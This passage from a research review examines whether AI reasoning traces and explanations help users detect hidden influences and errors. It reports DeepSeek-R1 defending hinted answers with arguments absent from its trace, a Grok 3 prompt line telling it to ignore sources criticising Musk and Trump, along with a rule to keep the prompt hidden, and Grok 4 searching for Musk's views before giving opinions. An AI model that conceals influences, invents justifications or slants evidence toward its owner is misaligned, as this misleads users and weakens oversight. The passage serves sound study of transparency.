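Such bare answers account for most of the cases Young examined in the models with the highest trace-only rates. That weakens any claim that the models are concealing the hint, since a single letter leaves out every reason. Chatbot users usually get an explanation with their answer, which has more room to mention an influence but also to give a false account. In its trace for a medical question, R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. But the hint pointed to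 option D, that diabetic patients are less prone to mineral deposits on catheters. In its answer, R1 defended D with an argument about dilute urine that appeared nowhere in its trace. Young looked closely at about 60 cases but gives no rate for invented arguments like this one, which would mislead users most.

The 55.4% is probably also somewhat too high because some of Young's keywords are ordinary words, although he calls keyword matching conservative since it misses paraphrases. "Source" counts as a mention of the metadata hint, and "evaluation" as a mention of the grading system. The traces typically ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so they could contain such words by accident, while a one-letter answer could not. A length limit also cut off some answers, which Young estimates added at most about 3 percentage points. Neither problem is likely to overturn the main result, because cases with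 a mention only in the trace outnumber those with a mention only in the answer by 121 to 1.

Young tested no closed models, so his figures don't measure how often a summary keeps a mention of the hint. His test also differs from ordinary use because the hint was part of the question, where a user could have seen it. In a real product, the influence may be a line in the system prompt or a page the model has retrieved, and a user reading only the answer may not know it exists.

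### Grok 3 and the instruction to ignore sources

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, and Musk promoted it as "maximally truth-seeking". Users soon shared replies in which it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. On 23 February, people on X began posting a line from Grok's own instructions: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." One of them, Wyatt Walls, identified it as part of the prompt that Grok uses when it returns search results, according to MacRumors (2025).

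An instruction like this filters the evidence before the model writes its answer. Grok could still search the web and link to real articles that supported its reply. A user who checked every link might find nothing wrong, because the links would not show which articles had been left out.

Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he blamed an employee who had edited the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the line once people pointed it out. When Nolan's magazine, Fortune, then asked Grok the same questions, Grok answered that Musk did amplify disinformation. This supports xAI's statement that it had reversed the change, but Fortune tested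 Grok too late to measure how much the instruction had altered its answers.

Babuschkin said the episode showed that "the system is working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) points out that the prompt also included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin answered that the instruction only prevented Grok from including the prompt in replies by accident. Both could be true, but a company that wants users to read its prompt can publish it.

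A reasoning trace may also have repeated the instruction, but the evidence that Nolan and The Decoder describe is the text of the prompt. The case therefore supports open prompts more directly than it supports visible reasoning. The prompt was also better evidence than a trace would have been, because a trace could get an instruction's wording wrong or mention an instruction that didn't exist. Here, users had the line itself, and xAI confirmed it.

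In April 2025, The Decoder asked Grok again who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok no longer named Musk or Trump and replied that the largest source was difficult to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered this way, even when the question was reworded. The Decoder took the consistency as a sign of deliberate modification, which is plausible. But this time it had no instruction to show, so new training or different search results could also explain the change, and xAI had nothing specific to confirm or reverse.

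### Grok 4 and the searches for Musk's views

In July 2025, users of the newly released Grok 4 noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations behind an answer about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, who learned of the behaviour from Howard, traces the discovery back through several earlier posts on X.

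In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports buying a month's subscription and reproducing the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict and requested a one-word answer. The trace began with statements that Grok had no personal opinions and that the topic was controversial. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance and searched X for posts from his account mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. The trace also included the line "Currently looking at his views to see if they guide the answer", and Grok answered "Israel".

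A user who read only that word would not have seen where Grok had looked. Willison had to expand the panel to see the searches, and Howard clicked another button to see that all the posts came from Musk.

Other people repeated the test on different topics. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reports that TechCrunch got Grok to search for Musk's views on abortion and US immigration, but not on innocuous subjects. The Decoder mentions a comparison in which Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. The answer about immigration included a section on its alignment with the views of xAI's founder, so in that case a user could have learned of the influence without opening the trace.

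eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* describes tests by the news agency AFP in which Grok consulted Musk on some questions but not on most. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls and then at Musk's posts, and noted that his latest ones didn't mention the election. It still said that a candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage might conflict with "Elon's vision". Willison also found a report from another user who had asked Grok the same question about Israel and Palestine. In that run, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

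On 15 July, xAI acknowledged the problem. It said that when asked for its opinion, Grok reasoned that an AI has none, but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk had said and align itself with that. xAI's remedy was the line, already mentioned, that told Grok to answer from independent analysis. In a follow-up note, Willison (2025) records a related change that told Grok not to search the web or X when people asked about its identity or preferences. That change responded to a separate incident in which Grok, asked for its surname, searched online and picked up a meme about it having called itself "MechaHitler".

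### What the searches could not settle

A search log is stronger evidence than the text around it, because the log comes from software carrying out a query, while the model writes its own trace and can misreport what it did. The pages and posts that Willison found in the panel could only have appeared if the searches had run, so there is little doubt that Grok looked for Musk's views.

It is much less certain whether those views changed the answer. The replications described here established how Grok searched, but they didn't measure how much the results affected its answers. Grok might have answered "Israel" anyway. The other user's "Palestine" came from a run without a search for Musk, but comparing the two runs can't settle the question because Grok's answers vary from run to run. If each answer were a coin toss and the search had no effect, two runs would still disagree half the time.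 A proper test, like the hint test, would run the same question many times with the search for Musk available and many times with it blocked, and then compare the answers. If Grok answered "Israel" in 80% of runs with the search and 50% without it, about 40 runs of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The trace also could not establish why Grok looked for its owner's view. An instruction was the obvious explanation, so Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions. Neither mentioned Musk, and the system prompt instructed Grok to seek sources representing all sides of a controversial question. Willison's best guess was that, because Grok had access to the facts that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, its reasoning often led to a search for Musk's views when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody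 at xAI had intended this.

A small change of wording gave Willison's guess some support. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of the two sides' arguments instead of the single word he had requested. This is consistent with questions about Grok's own opinion triggering the search for Musk, though it was a single run. One of the traces that Engadget quotes also refers to Grok being "built by xAI" just before it considers alignment with Musk's view.

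xAI's explanation agrees with Willison's. The company had access to the model and its training records, so it was in a much better position to know, but it also had an interest in presenting the behaviour as an accident. Its statement doesn't rule out that training had rewarded Grok for agreeing with Musk. When AFP asked Grok whether its programming included instructions to consult Musk, it replied that this was not the case. The published prompts are consistent with that reply, but the reply itself adds little, since models often give wrong accounts of why they answered as they did.

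Telling Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs may stop it from searching for them, but that search was what revealed his influence. If Grok had also learned in training to lean towards Musk's views, that tendency could remain without appearing in the search log. Finke and Casper measured favouritism in xAI's models that a search log would not reveal either, though it concerned news about AI companies rather than Musk's politics.

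### Why users caught these influences

In both cases, the influence was a short piece of text with Musk's name in it. A reader who didn't know how language models work could still see why it mattered that a chatbot from Musk's company was ignoring his critics or searching for posts "from:elonmusk". A slight preference in Grok's choice of words would have been much harder to recognise, even with the full trace visible.

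People were also looking for problems with Grok. Musk had advertised it as a truthful alternative to its competitors, and it had praised Adolf Hitler just days before the launch of Grok 4, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. A user who suspected something could easily test it and post a screenshot. Journalists and independent researchers then repeated the test, and xAI acted within days. Because a handful of sceptics had opened the panel, most users didn't have to open it themselves to benefit.

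An instruction to favour one brand of laptop would attract fewer sceptics. A screenshot of it would be less striking, and a user who saw it might not think it worth publishing. The Grok incidents show that exposure can work, but not how often it does, because nobody can count the instructions and searches that went unnoticed.

Outsiders may also have less to inspect now. With Grok 4.7, xAI gives developers a summary of the reasoning and encrypts both the full text and the output of tools that run on its own servers. A summary could still mention a search for Musk's posts, but the reader would depend on the summariser to include it.

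## How the effect of disclosure on users is measured

To find out how disclosure affects ordinary users, researchers give a disclosure to some participants and not to others, then compare the two groups. Their conclusion can depend on which measure they use.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

The simplest method is to ask people how much they trust the system, usually by having them rate statements such as "I can trust the information presented by the advisor" (*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, 2026). The ratings measure an attitude, which people may not act on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may trust a system because it agrees with them, or distrust it and still have to use it.

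More trust helps users only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose a user accepts 60% of a chatbot's answers, more or less at random, then accepts all of them after seeing its reasoning. The share of answers the user judges correctly rises from 58% to 90% if the chatbot is right 90% of the time, but falls from 46% to 30% if it is right only 30% of the time. A trust questionnaire could show the same increase in both cases. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of too little reliance. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own, while the AI advising them was right 87% of the time. They would have done better by accepting more of its advice, even without getting better at telling good advice from bad.

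Other measures record what people do. Agreement is how often their final decision matches the AI's, and switching is how often they change their answer after seeing the AI's. Neither takes account of whether the AI was right. Agreement also includes decisions that people would have reached anyway, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first answer already matched the advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review therefore collect an answer both before and after the advice, which allows two more useful rates:

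correct advice adopted = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

wrong advice resisted = right answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues estimate that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. The main problem was stubbornness, which an agreement score would not reveal. A drawback of the method is that people must answer before they see the advice. Chatbot users rarely do this, and it may make people more reluctant to change their minds.

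Sixteen of the 22 experiments also measured the accuracy of the final decision. Accuracy is closest to what users care about, but it mixes their judgement with the AI's. Anyone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without reading the disclosure. Many questions also have no answer key. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, as advice about laptops often is.

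### Confidence and the Brier score

Disclosure can also change how sure people are. Researchers can measure calibration by asking for a probability with each answer and computing the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the person's stated probability of being right, and o is 1 if they were right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25. Someone who is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24 on average. If a persuasive trace makes the same person say 80% without making them right more often, their average score worsens to 0.28.

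Something like this happened when Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer each time. Their accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% to 48.8%. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, went from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81. The explanation made them surer and no more accurate. (Five-point ratings are not probabilities, so they don't yield a Brier score without further assumptions.)

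The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a person can have one without the other. Someone who always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence gives no clue as to which answers are right. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) gives the opposite example of someone who is 100% confident when right and 99% confident when wrong. Their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but is badly miscalibrated.

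It is therefore worth separately measuring how well people's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports values of about 0.6 for people judging GPT-3.5's answers, where guessing would give 0.5. People who thought they knew the topic did not do detectably better.

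### Detecting an influence and correcting for it

An answer can be correct and still have been shaped by a sponsor, so none of these measures establishes whether people noticed the influence. To find out, researchers have to ask people about both influenced and uninfluenced answers. Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers who saw a sponsored recommendation say that a sponsor was involved, but so do 55 of another 100 who saw an unsponsored one. The shoppers are then suspicious of recommendations in general and can barely tell which ones are sponsored.

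To find out whether people also corrected for the influence, researchers measure the shift in choices or opinions. This takes three groups, and gives

share of the influence removed = (U − D) ÷ (U − B)

where B is the share of people who choose the sponsored product without the influence, U is the share with the influence undisclosed, and D is the share with it disclosed. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, U was 61.2% with the persuasive chatbot. Take the 22.4% for search placement as B, and suppose that a label had cut the chatbot's figure to 51.5%. The label would then have removed a quarter of the influence. A result above 100% would mean that people had over-corrected.

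Comparing users' average rating with the rating a product deserves is the most direct measure of whether a disclosure worked, but the average can hide individual errors. If a laptop deserves 7 out of 10, and half the shoppers rate it 9 after disclosure while the other half rate it 5, the average is correct even though every shopper is off by two points.

### An experiment with exam problems

An experiment published in May 2026 used several of these measures on reasoning traces. The researchers recruited participants online and showed each of them eight problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics from India's engineering entrance exam, with an AI's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to judge whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents whenever they judged rightly. Most could not solve the problems, so they depended heavily on what they were shown. There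 were five conditions, with 25 people in each:

- the answer alone
- the answer with the full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, written afterwards, of why it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, giving reasons why it might be correct and reasons why it might not

The researchers' main measure was false trust:

false trust = answers judged correct that were in fact wrong ÷ all answers judged correct

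| Condition | Answers judged correct | False trust | Accuracy of judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The false trust rate depends on the AI's accuracy as well as on the user. Someone who accepts every answer would have a rate of 50% here but only 10% with an AI that is right nine times in ten, so rates can't be compared across studies whose AIs differ in accuracy. The rate also doesn't count correct answers that people reject. A participant who accepted one correct answer and rejected the other seven answers would have a rate of zero, even though three of the rejected answers were correct.

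The researchers concluded that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since the trace and the two-sided explanation tied on accuracy, and false trust was lower with the trace than with the answer alone.

### Separating discernment from readiness to accept

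Signal detection theory offers a better test. It separates how well people distinguish two kinds of thing from how ready they are to say yes. It needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The study reports H directly. Because half of the AI's answers were right, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, so

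F = H + 1 − 2 × accuracy

For the trace, this is 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552. (Another of the study's tables has slightly different rates, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

Now suppose that every answer strikes a user as more or less plausible. Plausibility follows a bell curve for wrong answers and another, equally wide, for right answers. Measure it in standard deviations, with the average wrong answer at 0 and the average right answer at d′. The user accepts anything above some threshold t. Let z(x) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it. The share of wrong answers above the threshold gives z(F) = −t, and the share of right answers above it gives z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

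d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The distance d′, called sensitivity, is 0 for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. For the trace it is 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58. The usual measure of readiness to accept is c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)], which is negative when the person leans towards accepting.

| Condition | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Sensitivity d′ | Leaning c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
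| Answer alone | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Under this model, a person comparing a right answer with a wrong one would find the right one more plausible about 55% of the time with the answers alone, 66% with the traces and 65% with the two-sided explanations. People's skill was modest in every condition, but the traces improved it as much as the two-sided explanations did, so "not informative" is the wrong description of these results. The researchers also state that only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone, but by their own figures the summary did too.

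People were about as inclined to accept the AI's answer with the two-sided explanation as with the answer alone, and more inclined to accept it with the trace. Whether the trace's effect is harmful depends on how accurate the AI is. If the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would judge 73% of its answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. With an AI that was right 20% of the time, they would judge 51% correctly with the trace and 56% with the two-sided explanation. Berger and colleagues, who apply the same theory to AI advice, point out more generally that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person. The harm done by each kind of mistake matters too. For something like a drug dose, where a wrong answer could be dangerous, the two-sided explanation would probably be the better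 choice.

The study also asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, but such self-reports are a poor substitute for a test of understanding. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, which were written separately, and for only 56.5% of the traces, which came from the process that produced the answers. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly, which the researchers attributed to most of those answers being wrong.

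A weakness of two-sided explanations is that the model must argue against an answer even when it is right. For one correctly solved integral, the case against only listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting a sign wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives a worse example. Asked to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, ChatGPT cited proposals for future missions as evidence that more than one had. In the paper's experiment, which had 16 people per condition, people judged only 35% of claims correctly when ordinary explanations were wrong, compared with 49% with no help. Showing arguments for and against reduced over-reliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate overall than those who just read the relevant Wikipedia passages.

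This evidence all concerns whether people can spot a wrong answer. The exam experiment included no planted sponsor or hint to influence the AI's answers, so it can't establish whether a reasoning trace helps people see what influenced an answer.

### Small samples and equivalence tests

Each condition in the exam experiment had about 200 judgements, from 25 people who judged eight answers each. The trace and the two-sided explanation each raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points over the answer alone. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −3 to +16 points, so the data are compatible with a slight harm or a large benefit. The interval for the trace's gain in sensitivity, from about −0.1 to 0.9, also includes zero, and the interval for its effect on readiness to accept narrowly does too. These calculations treat all the judgements as independent, but each person made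 eight of them, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The experiment is thus too small to show that the two-sided explanation beats the trace, or even that either beats the answer alone, but this doesn't mean that the explanation and the trace have no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that a difference can be non-significant because it is negligible or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect it. In another of Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiments, people shown the AI's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its errors, and people shown written explanations corrected 16.2%. The differences between conditions were not significant (p = 0.055), but with only 20 people per condition, it would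 be rash to conclude that there was no difference.

To support a claim that two disclosures work about equally well, researchers need an equivalence test. They first decide how large a difference would have to be to matter, say 5 percentage points of accuracy. They then run one test in each direction to see whether the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. If both tests succeed, any remaining difference is too small to matter. In practice, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

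*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a replication of an experiment in which people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. The replication, with 184 people, found a difference of only 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, and an equivalence test ruled out any difference larger than 0.384 points. The test provided evidence against an effect of the size it was set up to find, which a non-significant result alone would not have done.

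The trace and the two-sided explanation fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. Their accuracies are identical in the sample, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points. By Lakens's formula, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 5 points would require about 1,640 judgements per condition, assuming there is no true difference. If each person made eight judgements, that would be roughly 205 people per condition instead of 25, and more if each person's judgements tend to go the same way.

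## Whether readers can understand and check the reasoning

In the exam experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants only had to judge whether an answer was correct. They could do that without following the reasoning, for instance by relying on how fluent it sounded. Other researchers have tested whether people can follow the reasoning, by planting a flaw in it and asking them to find it, or by asking which step influenced a later one.

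### Finding a planted flaw

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and a short description of a social situation. Each person also saw an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, with its step-by-step reasoning. The researchers chose moral questions because readers can't look up the answer and usually have an opinion of their own. They started with sound reasoning written by GPT-4V and edited most of it to contain one kind of flaw. An omission removed a premise or step that the conclusion needed. A contradiction made one step conflict with another. A hallucination added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

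Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and said whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

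Readers caught about two-thirds of the contradictions and hallucinations but only 39.4% of the omissions. Some of the omissions they caught were probably lucky guesses, since 15.5% of readers also reported an error in sound reasoning. By a signal-detection estimate, a reader comparing sound reasoning with flawed reasoning would find the flawed version more suspect about 70% of the time if the flaw was an omission, and about 85% if it was a contradiction or hallucination.

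An omission is hard to catch because the text contains no faulty statement for readers to notice. Park and colleagues also suggest that readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case some of the "missed" errors were reasonable readings. But omissions were the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models, and they matter most for disclosure. Leaving out the hint or sponsor behind an answer is also an omission, and probably one that is harder to notice than those in this experiment, because an argument can seem complete without mentioning a sponsor.

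Asking another AI to check the reasoning helps only somewhat. The six models that Park and colleagues tested found between 30% and 68% of the omissions. When prompted to look specifically for omissions, the checker found 90% of them but also flagged half of the sound reasoning.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "definitely" and "obvious" to others. Readers reported an error 50.4% of the time with the hedged tone, 47.0% with the neutral one and 40.5% with the confident one. Agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages appear to include responses to sound reasoning, because they average 46%, while the rates for the three kinds of flawed reasoning average 58%. A confident tone may have made readers less willing to report errors whether or not the reasoning was flawed, without making them much worse at telling good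 reasoning from bad. But error reports fell most for omissions, which suggests that the confident tone did hide some real flaws.

### Trust and agreement with the verdict

Trust was more closely related to agreement with the verdict than to the soundness of the reasoning. Trust correlated at 0.82 with agreement and at −0.45 with reporting an error, so people who reported an error tended to trust the system less.

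Part of that contrast comes from the format of the questions. People rated agreement and trust one after the other on the same seven-point scale, which encourages similar answers, whereas the question about errors allowed only yes or no. Trust was a full point lower for reasoning with a hallucination than for sound reasoning, so Park and colleagues go too far when they write that users often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws".

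Readers of flawed reasoning who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who reported none gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. This doesn't establish that noticing the flaw lowered trust, because people who already disliked the verdict may have looked harder for a flaw. If so, users would be least likely to check answers they find agreeable, which is where a flattering or slanted answer would do the most harm.

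Readers missed the flaw and also gave a high rating for agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with an omission, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with a hallucination. Dividing each figure by the share of readers who missed the flaw shows that 45%, 47% and 39% of those readers gave a high rating. Once readers miss a flaw, its type makes little difference to how much they rely on the reasoning, so omissions are riskier mainly because readers miss them more often.

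### The formats people prefer

A better layout might help readers check the reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in every format and kept 27 that it got right in all six. They then planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the traces.

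Each participant worked on three problems and saw each in all six formats. They picked out the important steps in one problem, looked for errors in another, and rated how much they would rely on the reasoning in the third. In the table below, a false alarm means reporting an error in a correct trace.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
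| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common result of several traces | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format, but readers located only 57.1% of its errors, compared with 95.5% for the plain trace. These percentages are consistent with 12 out of 21 errors and 21 out of 22, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The false-alarm rates are much less certain. The rates for the plain trace and the series of smaller problems are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference of about three judgements.

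Lim and colleagues describe a mismatch between the formats readers prefer and the formats that help them check the reasoning, but the evidence for it is limited. The plan beat the plain trace by only two votes, and the series of smaller problems was as popular as the plain trace and nearly as good for locating errors. Popularity is a poor guide to how well a format supports checking, but popular formats aren't always bad for it.

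When participants were asked which format made them most confident in a decision, 16 chose the plan and 4 chose the plain trace. But 16 said the plain trace made errors easiest to detect, and only 6 said the plan did. People seem to have liked the plan because it made them feel confident, though many of them recognised that the plain trace was easier to check.

To check a calculation, a reader has to follow each number from one line to the next, and a plan's headings and statements of intent probably make that harder. The plan format makes reasoning look organised, but it did little to help readers follow the argument. About 60% of responses identified a change of approach in the plan format, compared with 58% for the plain trace, and readers agreed slightly less about which step was key when they saw the plan.

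The 95.5% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use. Participants saw the same problem in six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare versions, while a chatbot user normally has only one. The mix of errors also differed between formats because, for the factual problems, the researchers planted errors only in the series of smaller problems and the template.

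### Two attempts at clearer traces

A raw trace can run to thousands of words, much of it repetition. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a second AI model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a solution and checking it. Readers see a one-sentence summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. One version shows the phases as blocks and the other as a timeline.

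Eighteen people tried the raw trace and both visual versions of ReTrace, with a different problem for each. Their summaries of the model's strategy, scored from 0 to 2, had a median of 1.5 with either version of ReTrace and 1 with the raw trace. They also found the work less demanding with ReTrace. One participant called the raw trace "a book without chapters", and 17 of the 18 preferred one of the visual versions.

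ReTrace made it easier to see what the model had spent its time on. Several participants were surprised by how much of the trace was re-checking, which made up 88% of the steps in one problem. Participants' estimates of that share were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points with the raw trace and 0.3 with ReTrace. This hardly tested understanding, because ReTrace displayed the figure. On the harder task of finding the step where the model became confident, 13 people were right with the blocks, 11 with the raw trace and 8 with the timeline.

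The study can't show whether ReTrace helps people catch wrong answers, because the problems were easy and 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly in every condition. Felder and colleagues don't claim that the trace matches the model's internal computation, so a reader could fully understand the trace and still be wrong about what produced the answer.

*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a system that writes each reasoning step so that a reader can check it without looking elsewhere. The system also labels each step's goal and premises and highlights the earlier steps it depends on. Eighty people used either this system or an ordinary reasoning trace to check four solutions to school maths problems, two of which were wrong. When they reported an error, they explained it to the model, which then tried again.

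| Measure | User-centred trace | Ordinary trace |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

The gains in ease of use and usefulness were statistically significant, and the other differences were not. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from −17 to +5 percentage points, so the new format is unlikely to have improved people's judgement by much. The correction rates include only people who had spotted at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 who used the new format and 24 of the 43 who used the ordinary trace. More than half of all participants therefore missed both wrong solutions to school maths problems, while giving the system an average trust rating of about 6 out of 7.

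The self-contained steps made the new traces about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that this extra length may have cancelled out the benefits. That is plausible, because repeating premises gives readers more to read.

Other designs have helped people find more errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), an experiment with 125 people, participants detected 73.5% of errors with an ordinary trace, 80.6% with an interactive version and 85.6% with an interactive graph of the reasoning. But a designer who only asks users whether a format seems useful could easily choose one that doesn't help them find errors.

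### Telling a genuine explanation from an invented one

An explanation may misrepresent how an answer came about without containing any visible error. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were news reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. Some of the AI's suggestions came with its ordinary explanation, and others came with a false one that the researchers had told it to give.

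When people rated each response separately, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to their trust, which averaged close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones but above a response with no reasons, only a claim of careful thought. Palod and colleagues cite the study as a sign that self-reported trust doesn't distinguish good explanations from bad.

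When people could compare explanations, they may have ranked the false ones lower because those fitted the headlines less well, not because they recognised them as false. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed the ordinary explanations were accurate, which other research gives reason to doubt. But the separate ratings are closer to everyday use, where a chatbot gives one explanation and the user has no honest version to compare it with.

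### Noticing an influence

A reader can confirm that every statement in a trace is true and still miss an influence. Suppose the trace for the sponsored laptop accurately lists a fourteen-hour battery, a bright screen and a light case, and then recommends that laptop. The sponsor's influence lies in the selection of facts, because the trace omits a cheaper rival with a longer battery life.

Detection rates for planted errors don't measure P(noticed, given shown), the chance that a user notices an influence that the trace mentions. An error in a trace can have no influence, like the wrong side length that the model later ignored in the triangle problem. A trace can also show an influence without containing any error, as when Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts and found real ones.

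Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces for easy maths problems from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again to see whether it changed. Eighty graduates then answered 50 questions each. For each question, they saw how a later sentence had changed and picked, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed it.

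Readers chose the correct sentence 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. No reader scored above 48%, and those who took longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct only about 40% of the time.

In one problem, a man runs sprints of 60 metres. The sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" in the trace depended on the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might naturally think it depended on an earlier sentence giving the distance, but the model probably didn't need that sentence because the distance was also in the question.

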